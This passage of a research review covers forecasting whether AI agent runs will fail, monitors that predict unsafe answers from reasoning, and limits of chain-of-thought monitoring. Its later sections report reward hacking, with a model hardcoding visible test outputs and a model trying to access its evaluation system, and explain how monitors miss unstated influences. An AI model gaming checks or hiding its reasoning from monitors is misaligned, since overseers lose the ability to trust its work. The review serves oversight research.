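An operator who stops a run and doesn't retry it can't rescue a failure, and loses every success that the forecaster flags by mistake. The only benefit is the compute saved. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *StopLoss*, work out when this is worthwhile. Let g be the share of the agent's running cost that stopping avoids, m the cost of the forecasts as a share of the same total, and k the share of successful runs stopped. The cost per solved task changes by a factor of

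(1 − g + m) / (1 − k)

so stopping lowers the cost per solved task only if g is greater than m + k.

In one test, Claude Opus 5 forecast the results of runs by Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its forecasts had the highest AUROC in the study, 0.747, and stopping runs early saved 16.0% of the total running cost. But the forecasts cost 44.9% of that total, and 4.3% of the runs that would have succeeded were stopped. The cost per solved task was therefore multiplied by (1 − 0.160 + 0.449)/(1 − 0.043) = 1.35, an increase of about 35%.

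Liang and colleagues' own forecaster is much cheaper. It averages the scores of five fine-tuned copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. These copies are separate from the acting model and read only the text of the last three steps. The forecaster makes a forecast at step 5 and every three steps after that. It was trained on runs from GPT models, and the researchers set each stopping threshold to stop at most 5% of a set of runs known to have succeeded. The table shows the results on new tasks. SWE-bench Pro is a harder set of software issues, and the test used three of its code repositories.

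| Benchmark and acting model | AUROC | Successes stopped | Failures stopped | Change in cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.622 | 1.0% | 5.0% | −4.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.561 | 0% | 0% | +0.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.614 | 27.8% | 43.5% | −24.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.579 | 8.4% | 19.8% | −30.6% |

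The AUROC here compares runs that have cost about the same so far. The saving on SWE-bench Verified is fragile because it comes from stopping only about six failures. On SWE-bench Pro, the stopping that produced the saving with GPT-5.6 Luna also ended 40 of the 144 runs that would have succeeded (28%), far more than the 5% the researchers had aimed for. They suggest that this happened partly because longer runs go through more checks. Cost per solved task can fall even if the agent solves far fewer tasks, so it is a poor measure for anyone who needs a particular task done.

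### Forecasts from the acting model's own signals

Pham, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2026), in *AgentStop*, wanted to save battery power on laptops that run agents locally. Their forecaster, an ensemble of decision trees, uses the probabilities of the ten least likely words or word fragments that the acting model wrote at each step, the step's length, and how much it repeats the previous step. The forecaster adds almost no computation, but many commercial models don't reveal the probabilities it needs.

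With an agent built on Qwen3-Coder-30B, which solved 18.8% of SWE-bench Verified, the AUROC was between 0.6 and 0.7 during the first ten steps. Stopping at step 5 reduced the energy wasted on failed runs by 18% to 19% and lost fewer than 5% of the successes. On web questions with the small Qwen3-1.7B, the method did no better than simple rules. Pham and colleagues also found that stopping too early can increase the waste, because it wastes the energy used on runs that would have succeeded. They did not test whether a forecaster trained on one acting model works for another.

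The forecaster in *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the acting model's activations, so it also needs access to the model itself. A separate linear probe forecasts the chance of failure after each of the first six rounds, and the software stops the run if that chance is above the round's threshold. The operator chooses the share of successful runs that must survive all six checks, which the paper calls recall.

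Setting each threshold separately doesn't guarantee the overall share. If two checks each let 98% of successes through, 98% survive both if the checks stop the same runs, but only 96% survive if they stop different ones. Ruan and colleagues therefore choose the thresholds together:

1. They choose one of six survival targets for each round, from 85% to 100%, which gives 46,656 combinations.
2. For each combination, they use successful calibration runs to set the thresholds, with a margin for the small number of runs.
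3. They replay a second set of runs and discard every combination that doesn't beat the operator's overall target by at least 2 percentage points.
4. They keep the combination that saves the most and test it on new tasks. If no combination meets the target, the software stops nothing.

With a target of 90%, this saved 60.2% of the tokens that Qwen2.5-7B generated in TextCraft, a text-based crafting game. The best single check saved 40.1%. Across three small acting models and two environments, the savings ranged from 24.7% to 60.2%. Savings on ALFWorld were smaller, at 19.7% for Qwen2.5-7B and 4.3% for Qwen3-1.7B.

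To show with 95% confidence that the software would stop at most 5% of the runs that would otherwise succeed, an operator needs at least 59 new successful runs, none of which the software would have stopped. Lowering that limit to 1% at the same confidence requires at least 299 such runs.

Ruan and colleagues conclude that activations reveal failure before behaviour does. At a 95% target with Qwen3-1.7B on WebShop, probes saved 41.6% of tokens, while a forecaster using a few simple measures of behaviour saved 9.9%. But all the AUROCs they report pool different tasks, even though their TextCraft data include eight attempts at each task. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found almost no early signal in activations when they compared attempts at the same task. Much of the saving may therefore come from recognising hard tasks.

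### Restarting or switching models

Compute saved by stopping a failing run can be used for another attempt, which might succeed. Wang and colleagues combined their forecaster, FailFast, with a restart method called RestartSmart. After FailFast raises an alarm, the same acting model starts the task again without the old conversation, but it can inspect the code edits from the stopped run and apply or discard them. They compared this with a cold restart, in which the model gets nothing from the stopped run.

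In the most aggressive setting, FailFast stopped 38.8% of Qwen3.6-27B's runs. About 22.8% of all runs were stopped when they would have failed, and 16.0% were stopped when they would have succeeded. The table shows the result of each kind of restart.

| After the alarm | Stopped failures rescued | Stopped successes lost | Net change in points | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold restart | 20.2% | 27.5% | +0.2 | 18.2% |
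| Restart with old edits | 28.9% | 8.8% | +5.2 | 43.8% |

Restarting with the old edits gains 6.6 points (22.8 × 0.289) and loses 1.4 (16.0 × 0.088), a net gain of 5.2. A cold restart gains 4.6 points and loses 4.4. The alarms are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the type of restart. Even a cold restart solved 72.5% of the stopped successes again, and access to the old edits raised that share to 91.2%.

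Shi and Assunção recommend judging an alarm by whether the action it triggers fixes the failure, and comparing actions at equal numbers of attempts. Comparing against a cold restart equalises the number of attempts but not the number of tokens. RestartSmart lets a run continue until its edits settle before stopping it, which accounts for some of the extra tokens.

The operator can also switch to a stronger model. *SWE-Router* (Son, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) lets a cheap model work for a few turns. A separate 7-billion-parameter forecaster then reads the issue and those turns and estimates whether the cheap model will succeed. If the estimate is too low, a preview version of Gemini 3 Pro starts the task from scratch. A false alarm does less harm here than when the run simply stops, because the stronger model will often solve the task too. It mainly costs money. Gemini 3 Pro solved 70.4% of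 SWE-bench Verified for $391, while DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 62.4% for $23.

Son and colleagues score a method for choosing between the two models on a scale from 0 to 1. A score of 0 is no better than choosing at random, and 1 means matching the strong model's success rate at the cheap model's cost. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the cheap model, the score was 0.627 when the forecaster was given only the issue and 0.780 when it was also given two turns of work. The added turns didn't improve the AUROC for predicting DeepSeek-V3.2's success, which went from 0.620 to 0.605.

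The score can rise without a better AUROC because a good choice also depends on which tasks the stronger model can solve. The test had only 100 issues, so some of the gain could be due to chance. On a separate set of artificial bugs, reading two turns lowered the score for GPT-5-mini from 0.626 to 0.482. Son and colleagues prove that more information can never hurt an ideal decision-maker, so this drop suggests that their trained forecaster isn't ideal.

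### Choosing tasks with a fixed budget

Tokens saved on one run can also be used on a different task. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested this by replaying recorded runs under a fixed token budget. At each turn, a rule picks a task and draws one of that task's recorded runs at random. The run's tokens are subtracted from the budget, and a task is removed from the list once it is solved. The score is the number of tasks solved before the budget runs out.

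One rule goes through the tasks in order. Another, Thompson sampling, uses a different model's results to estimate which tasks are easy. If the other model solved a task nine times out of ten, Thompson sampling starts with a Beta(10, 2) distribution for the chance of success, whose mean is 0.83. If the other model solved it once out of ten, the starting distribution is Beta(2, 10), whose mean is 0.17. Thompson sampling draws a random value from each task's distribution, divides it by the task's average cost and picks the task with the highest result. It updates that task's distribution after each attempt.

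Given 2 million tokens and 500 tasks, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B solved 53 tasks when it attempted them in order and 162 with Thompson sampling. It solved 173 with a rule that used every task's true success rate.

The researchers then tested stopping runs early on 250 tasks with Laguna-XS.2, using the rebuilt Automata forecaster after five turns. Taking tasks in order and stopping unpromising runs was no better than taking them in order without stopping any, and it solved 17 to 49 fewer tasks than Thompson sampling, depending on the budget. Adding the forecaster to Thompson sampling led to 0.6 to 4.2 fewer solved tasks, differences small enough to be due to chance.

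In simulations of forecasters with known within-task AUROCs, stopping runs began to help at an AUROC of about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens and about 0.93 with 5 million. Real early forecasters reach only 0.50 to 0.55. When the simulated forecaster's errors fell mostly on hard tasks, it needed an AUROC between 0.90 and 1.00 for stopping to help. On the Qwen3-Coder runs, even perfect forecasts didn't help at budgets up to 10 million tokens, though they did at 25 million. The budget probably matters because a small one goes mostly to easy tasks, where there are few failing runs to stop.

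### How both results can be right

The papers that report savings compare stopping runs early with finishing every run, while the replay compares it with choosing better tasks. Suppose an agent solves an easy task in nine of ten attempts and a hard one in one of ten, and every full run uses one unit of resources. A forecaster can tell only which task is hard, and it stops every run of that task halfway.

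| Method | Cost | Successful runs | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish every run | 20 | 10 | 2.00 |
| Stop hard-task runs halfway | 15 | 9 | 1.67 |
| Never start the hard task | 10 | 9 | 1.11 |

Stopping runs based on the forecast lowers the cost per success by 17%, although the forecaster ranks runs of the same task no better than chance (AUROC 0.5). An operator who knew in advance which task was hard would save much more by not starting it.

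The timing of the forecast also matters. The replay's forecaster acted after five turns, whereas FailFast waits at least 20 steps, by which time runs may contain more evidence of failure. Failed runs also tend to be long, so even a late alarm can save many tokens. At a setting meant to stop 5% of successful runs, FailFast saved 20.4% of Qwen3.6-27B's tokens. A rule based only on the number of steps saved 11.4%, more than half as much, without reading the run. For the other three acting models, FailFast saved between 14.6% and 16.0%.

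The acting models also differ. Ruan and colleagues saved the most with acting models of 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, and failures by weaker agents may be easier to spot early.

The replay gives task selection some advantages. Its rules use each task's average cost, calculated from all the recorded runs, and the Thompson sampling results above also use another model's record on the same tasks. An operator with entirely new tasks has neither. The replay also lets the agent skip hard tasks, which doesn't help someone who needs a particular bug fixed. If every task must get one attempt, the relevant comparison is with finishing every run, and the reported savings apply. The replay tested only early alarms, so it doesn't show whether a late forecaster such as FailFast would still save anything once the operator had chosen the tasks well.

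## A monitor that forecasts unsafe answers, and what weaker overseers can do

An overseer may also need to stop a run because the result would be harmful, even if the model would do the task well. *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (Chan, Yong and Bach, 2025) tested whether a forecaster can tell from a model's reasoning if the model will refuse a harmful request or help with it.

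The requests came from three benchmarks, each with an automatic evaluator that marks answers as safe or unsafe and counts refusals as safe. The five acting models have 7 to 32 billion parameters. Two are R1-Llama-8B and R1-Qwen-7B, which Park and colleagues also used. The other three are from the s1.1 series, whose developers fine-tuned existing models on 1,000 examples of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning about science and mathematics. Such training improves reasoning but weakens a model's earlier training to refuse. On StrongReject, a set of 313 harmful requests, only about 27% of s1.1-7B's answers were safe.

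Each model wrote one reasoning trace per request. Chan and colleagues cut the trace after every sentence and had the model answer immediately from each resulting prefix. A trace of 500 tokens has about 33 sentences, so StrongReject gave 10,263 prefixes with labelled answers for s1.1-7B. In the main test, the forecaster predicts the answer that comes directly after the prefix.

### Text forecasters and a probe

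Most of the forecasters read text. Chan and colleagues prompted three OpenAI models (GPT-4.1, the smaller GPT-4.1-nano and the reasoning model o4-mini) and fine-tuned ModernBERT, a small language model suited to classifying text. They also ran each benchmark's own evaluator on the reasoning and predicted an unsafe answer if it marked the reasoning as harmful.

The other main forecaster was a linear probe. It took the acting model's last-layer activations at the end of the latest sentence, compressed them to 50 numbers and computed their weighted sum.

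The table shows F1 scores for s1.1-7B, out of 100. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of "safe" predictions that were right and R is the share of safe answers that the forecaster predicted were safe. The "always safe" row is calculated from the share of safe answers in each dataset. On StrongReject, where 27% of answers are safe, it is 2 × 0.27/(1 + 0.27), or 43%.

| Forecaster | StrongReject | SORRY-Bench | HarmBench |
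|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict "safe" | 43 | 39 | 50 |
| ModernBERT | 43.6 | 31.9 | 65.0 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 52.1 | 50.9 | 55.0 |
| Benchmark's evaluator | 51.8 | 52.0 | 58.7 |
| Probe | 69.1 | 71.1 | 73.7 |

GPT-4.1-nano was only 5 to 12 points better than a rule that ignores the reasoning. The probe was 24 to 32 points better.

Seven computer science graduate students also made predictions, for 60 prefixes. Those who first received 100 labelled examples had an average F1 of 52 and an accuracy of 76%. Those who received none did slightly better, with an F1 of 57 and an accuracy of 78%. If the 60 prefixes had the same mix of safe and unsafe answers as the StrongReject data, always predicting "unsafe" would have been right 73% of the time. The probe, trained on the same 100 examples, had a higher F1 than both the students and GPT-4.1.

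The probe's advantage is less clear when forecasters are scored only on ranking. The area under the precision-recall curve measures how well a forecaster ranks safe answers above unsafe ones across all thresholds. The table compares the probe with the best text forecaster for each acting model on StrongReject.

| Acting model | F1, best text | F1, probe | Ranking, best text | Ranking, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
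| s1.1-7B | 52.1 | 69.1 | 58.7 | 73.3 |
| s1.1-14B | 46.8 | 54.8 | 58.4 | 58.6 |
| s1.1-32B | 66.6 | 75.1 | 76.5 | 83.1 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 44.0 | 56.3 | 53.2 | 52.7 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 52.4 | 58.0 | 61.1 | 54.2 |

The probe has the best F1 for all five models but ranks answers clearly better for only two. For R1-Llama-8B, a text forecaster ranks them better. A likely reason F1 and ranking differ is that the probe learned its cutoff from the acting model's own answers, while the evaluators used a cutoff meant for judging finished answers. Part of the probe's lead therefore probably comes from training on outcomes, which a text forecaster could also do.

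### Why the text can mislead

In one StrongReject example, the model reasoned that the request was illegal and that it should not respond, but then gave harmful instructions. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, found the opposite in some partial traces, which contained a plan to comply but were followed by a safe answer.

The students said they had looked at the length of the reasoning and at words such as "illegal", but found no consistent link between these and the answer. Chan and colleagues think the labelled examples may have made matters worse by drawing attention to such cues.

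The written reasoning may also not reflect when the model reached its decision. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) used the activations of nine open models to estimate when each had settled on the correct answer, and compared this with when the answer appeared in the text. The two agreed at 61.9% of steps on average, and between 4% and 92% depending on the model and benchmark. Most mismatches came after the activations had settled, while the reasoning continued in the text. Replacing the text at these steps hardly changed the accuracy of the final answers. The method looks for the exact answer in the text, so it measures timing only roughly.

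The acting model computes its activations from the same text that an outside reader sees, so they contain no extra facts about the run. They do reflect how this particular model has processed that text. An outside reader sees arguments for and against helping and has to guess how much weight the model will give them. The probe reads numbers that the model uses to produce its next words. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that they found a correlation, which could fail in other settings.

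A probe needs access to the acting model's activations and labelled outcomes from its runs, although fifty examples were enough to be useful in this study. An outside language model can read any run without needing labelled outcomes first, and it can give reasons for its forecast.

Better text forecasters may also close some of the gap. Anwar and colleagues repeated the test with R1-Qwen-7B and measured balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on safe answers and accuracy on unsafe answers, so guessing gives 50%. On HarmBench, GPT-4.1-nano scored 60.5%, a newer 35-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 63.8%, and a probe scored 71.4%. On the other two benchmarks, the probe beat the Qwen model by 4 to 6 points.

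### Recognising the request

Chan and colleagues also tested how early the probe can predict the answer that follows the complete trace. For s1-7B, the probe's F1 was about 50 with none of the reasoning and rose steadily to between 75 and 80 with all of it. They conclude that a reliable forecast needs about half of the trace. The operator sets the length of the reasoning in advance, so a live monitor could be set to make its forecast at the halfway point.

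Forecasts far ahead were weaker. When s1.1-7B had 4,000 tokens for reasoning, probes given 30 to 40 sentences predicted the answer 50 sentences later with an F1 of 50 to 60. Probes given at most 5 sentences had an F1 of 35 to 40 for distant answers. Probes trained only on immediate answers were better at forecasting distant answers than probes trained to look ahead. Chan and colleagues suggest that whether the model complies is largely determined early.

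The same pattern could arise if the probe is partly detecting the kinds of request that the model usually refuses. The test requests were new to the probe, so it couldn't have memorised them. But StrongReject's requests fall into six categories, and a model may refuse most of those in one category and few in another. When the probe is given no reasoning, its F1 of about 50 must come from the request and the overall share of safe answers.

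The rise from 50 to at least 75 suggests that the reasoning helps the forecast, since the request stays the same. The rise doesn't show how much of the final score reflects the particular attempt. A trace often restates and classifies the request, which could make the type of request easier to detect in the activations.

The design can't separate these explanations because it includes only one trace per request. Researchers would need many traces per request, as in Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues' tests of repeated runs by coding agents.

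Every request in the study was also harmful, so the results can't show how often the probe would raise a false alarm on ordinary requests.

Anwar and colleagues use a measure that does remove the effect of the request. For a request x, they sample n pairs of reasoning z and output o, and score each pair as

r_i = (1/|o_i|) × [log π(o_i | x, z_i) − log((1/n) Σ_k π(o_i | x, z_k))]

where |o_i| is the length of the output. The first term is the log-probability of the output after its own reasoning. The second uses the output's average probability after all the traces sampled for that request. If an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.4 on average, the difference is log 2, or 0.69. If any of the traces would have led to the same output equally often, it is zero, however predictable the output is from the request.

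They used this score to train acting models to write more informative reasoning, while limiting changes in how the models respond to given reasoning. On HarmBench, balanced accuracy rose from 63.8% to 74.6% for the Qwen forecaster and from 71.4% to 80.2% for the probe. The share of unsafe answers also fell, from 25.7% to 19.0%, so the forecasters were tested on a different mix of cases. These accuracy figures still combine different requests.

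### Forecasts as a tool for weaker overseers

Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems whose work the supervisor can't fully check. The supervisor may be a person or a weaker model that people trust more. For example, if a strong model writes a long proof, a weaker model may be unable to follow it and may approve a false step because it sounds convincing.

A weaker model can forecast the chance that proof-checking software will accept a proof, rather than judge the proof itself. When the run ends, the software checks the proof, and anyone can score the forecast against the result. This argument for using forecasts is an inference from the experiments, most of which aimed to improve search or save compute.

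Suppose an overseer forecasts about a 0.9 chance of success for each of 100 runs, and 78 succeed. The standard error is √(0.78 × 0.22/100), or about 0.04, so the forecasts are clearly too high. The operator can now treat 0.9 from this overseer as roughly 0.78 for similar runs, without anyone having to solve the tasks or understand the overseer's reasons. Checking an overseer's verdict on an individual step, however, usually requires someone who can judge that step.

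A good track record can come entirely from recognising hard tasks, so the operator should compare it with that of a run-blind predictor.

There is limited evidence on how much weaker an overseer can be than the model it oversees and still be useful. Wang, Lyu and colleagues' forecaster caught some failures of coding models many times its size. In mathematics, Wang, Zhou and colleagues' small value model helped the largest acting model least. Neither experiment isolates the effect of the capability gap, because the acting models also differ in other ways.

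Chan and colleagues' results suggest that forecasting well depends on more than general ability. GPT-4.1 is far more capable than s1.1-7B, but it forecast less well than a probe that doesn't process text. For this task, having outcomes and activations from the acting model apparently helped more than general intelligence.

### A new model has no track record

An overseer's record with one acting model may not apply to the next, as Cao's results for GPT-5-mini showed. Recalibrating its forecasts requires outcomes from the new model.

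These outcomes are available quickly when a task can be checked automatically. An operator can first use the new model on tasks where failure does little harm, record every forecast and let all the runs finish. Training the forecaster on several models may also help, as it did for Xiao and colleagues, although their forecaster read complete answers.

This reply works only if the trial tasks resemble the real ones. It also gives little assurance about rare disasters, because 50 good results are compatible with a failure rate of several percent. Until the record is long enough, the operator has to rely on other safeguards, such as limits on what the new model can access.

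### Tasks without a reliable check

Software can test a program or check a formal proof, but it can't reliably determine whether a research plan is wise or a policy will work. The overseer can't build a track record on tasks like these if it never gets a trustworthy result.

A substitute check can fill the gap but introduces its own errors. Chan and colleagues' labels come from automatic evaluators, so their probe learned to predict the evaluators' decisions. Suppose a check accepts every good answer and also 20% of bad ones. If half of the answers are good, 60% will pass, and forecasts calibrated to the check will be 10 points too high on average. If only 10% are good, 28% will pass, and the forecasts will be 18 points too high. The error is largest on hard tasks, where overseers most need accurate forecasts.

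The most promising reply is to have experts examine a small random sample in depth and use their conclusions to correct the forecasts. Encouragingly, Xiao and colleagues removed most of their forecaster's calibration error on trivia questions by using a small sample of graded answers. But trivia questions have known answers. For work that even experts can't judge, the operator has to assume that a record from checkable tasks carries over, and can't test that assumption directly.

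Anwar and colleagues' training needs no labels, so it could be used on such tasks. It makes the reasoning more informative about what the model will produce, but doesn't address whether the output is any good.

### Stronger models and less readable reasoning

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found across 17 models that failing runs get harder to spot as the acting model becomes more capable. If this trend continues, overseers will have the weakest signal of failure for the most capable models, which they most need to oversee.

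The written reasoning, often called the chain of thought, may also become less useful. Some researchers have argued that it should reveal how a model reached its answer whenever the model needed it to get there. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on four models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 4 families in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*.

They removed one fact at a time from a problem, such as a patient's sex from a difficult medical case, and measured how much less often the model gave the same answer. If p₁ is the rate with the fact and p₀ the rate without it, the fact must have influenced at least

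R = (p₁ − p₀)/p₁

of the answers given with the fact present. For example, if the model makes the correct diagnosis in 50% of attempts with the patient's sex and 40% without it, sex influenced at least a fifth of the correct diagnoses. If the reasoning names it as a factor in only 2% of them, a monitor that reads the reasoning will miss most of that influence.

Bürger and colleagues then kept only cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the answer without reasoning first. On the medical task, the patient's sex still influenced at least 19% of correct answers and a clinical attribute at least 24%, but the reasoning almost never acknowledged either. A model can need written reasoning for one part of a problem and still use another fact without mentioning it. Bürger and colleagues expect reasoning to be more revealing when a model has to spend many consecutive steps on the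 fact in question.

These failures concern why a model gave an answer. A forecaster that predicts only success or failure doesn't need those reasons, so the experiment doesn't show that outcome forecasts will fail. The failures are a bigger problem for an overseer who wants to know whether a correct answer depended on something improper.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines how training affects a model's ability to solve problems without written reasoning and its ability to control what its reasoning contains, two indirect indicators of how well that reasoning can be monitored. Models that predicted text better after their initial training could do more without written reasoning, and some architecture changes had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase control. The researchers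 call both indicators imperfect but conclude that reasoning will become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent.

The conclusion is less reassuring than OpenAI's view in March 2026, when its paper *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that frontier models had little control over their reasoning text. More broadly, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, from the UK AI Security Institute, that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

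There is also a theoretical argument that keeping a model's reasoning readable limits its performance. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, prove that training a model only on whether its final answers are correct puts no limit on how far its language can drift from human language. They also prove that any limit on this drift limits the highest score the model can reach. But their measure of drift covers answers as well as reasoning. A model that wrote plain English and was always certain of the correct answer would count as having drifted very far, because people are sometimes wrong. The proof therefore doesn't show that a model has to write unreadable reasoning to perform well.

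Training can also restore some readability. Anwar and colleagues had a language model rate reasoning from 0 to 4 on whether people could follow it and whether it included every step needed for the answer. The reasoning of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, scored 3.79 on graduate-level science questions. Training it to write shorter reasoning lowered the score to 3.48. Their method then recovered 56% of the drop in score while keeping 80% of the reduction in length.

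For outcome forecasts, the strongest reply is that the track record would show a fading signal. If stronger models give fewer signs of failure, the forecasts will separate successes from failures less well, and their scores will fall. An overseer who judges reasoning by reading it might not notice that it has become less informative. Forecasters can also use evidence that doesn't depend on readable reasoning, such as test results and the finished work. This argument is an inference, and although the track record can show an operator that the forecasts have stopped working, it can't supply a new signal.

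### Passing the check without doing the task

A forecaster learns to predict whatever the check measures. If the acting model can pass the check without doing what its operator intended, a correct forecast of success may be useless.

Anwar and colleagues' programming experiment shows how large the difference can be. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to have this fault, then gave it 192 new problems, each with some tests it could see and others it couldn't. About 97.5% of its programs passed the visible tests, but only 11.2% passed all the tests. Most of the others simply returned the expected results for the visible tests.

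A forecaster that answered 0.975 for every one of these programs would have a nearly perfect Brier score of about 0.02 on the visible tests. On the full tests, the same forecasts would score 0.84, far worse than the 0.25 from always answering 0.5, and an operator could not tell this from the visible-test results.

This model was an artificial case, but models also try to cheat without such training. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that a model repeatedly tried to access the evaluation system itself when a configuration mistake had made its cybersecurity task impossible.

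The best response is to score forecasts on a stricter check than the one the acting model is trying to pass. The operator can keep some tests hidden and have a person review a random sample of the work that passes. A forecaster can then give one probability for passing the visible tests and another for passing the stricter check. A large difference between them would be a reason to look more closely. Hidden tests can still miss what the operator wanted, so human review remains necessary, but it is possible only for work that the reviewers can judge.

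Reading the reasoning can help here because it may reveal an intention that the tests miss. After Anwar and colleagues trained the faulty model further with their method, the share of programs that passed all the tests rose from 11.2% to 48.6%. Another 26.6% still passed only the visible tests. A monitor given only the reasoning flagged 37% of these faulty programs, up from 1.4% before the training, and wrongly flagged about 4% of the rest.
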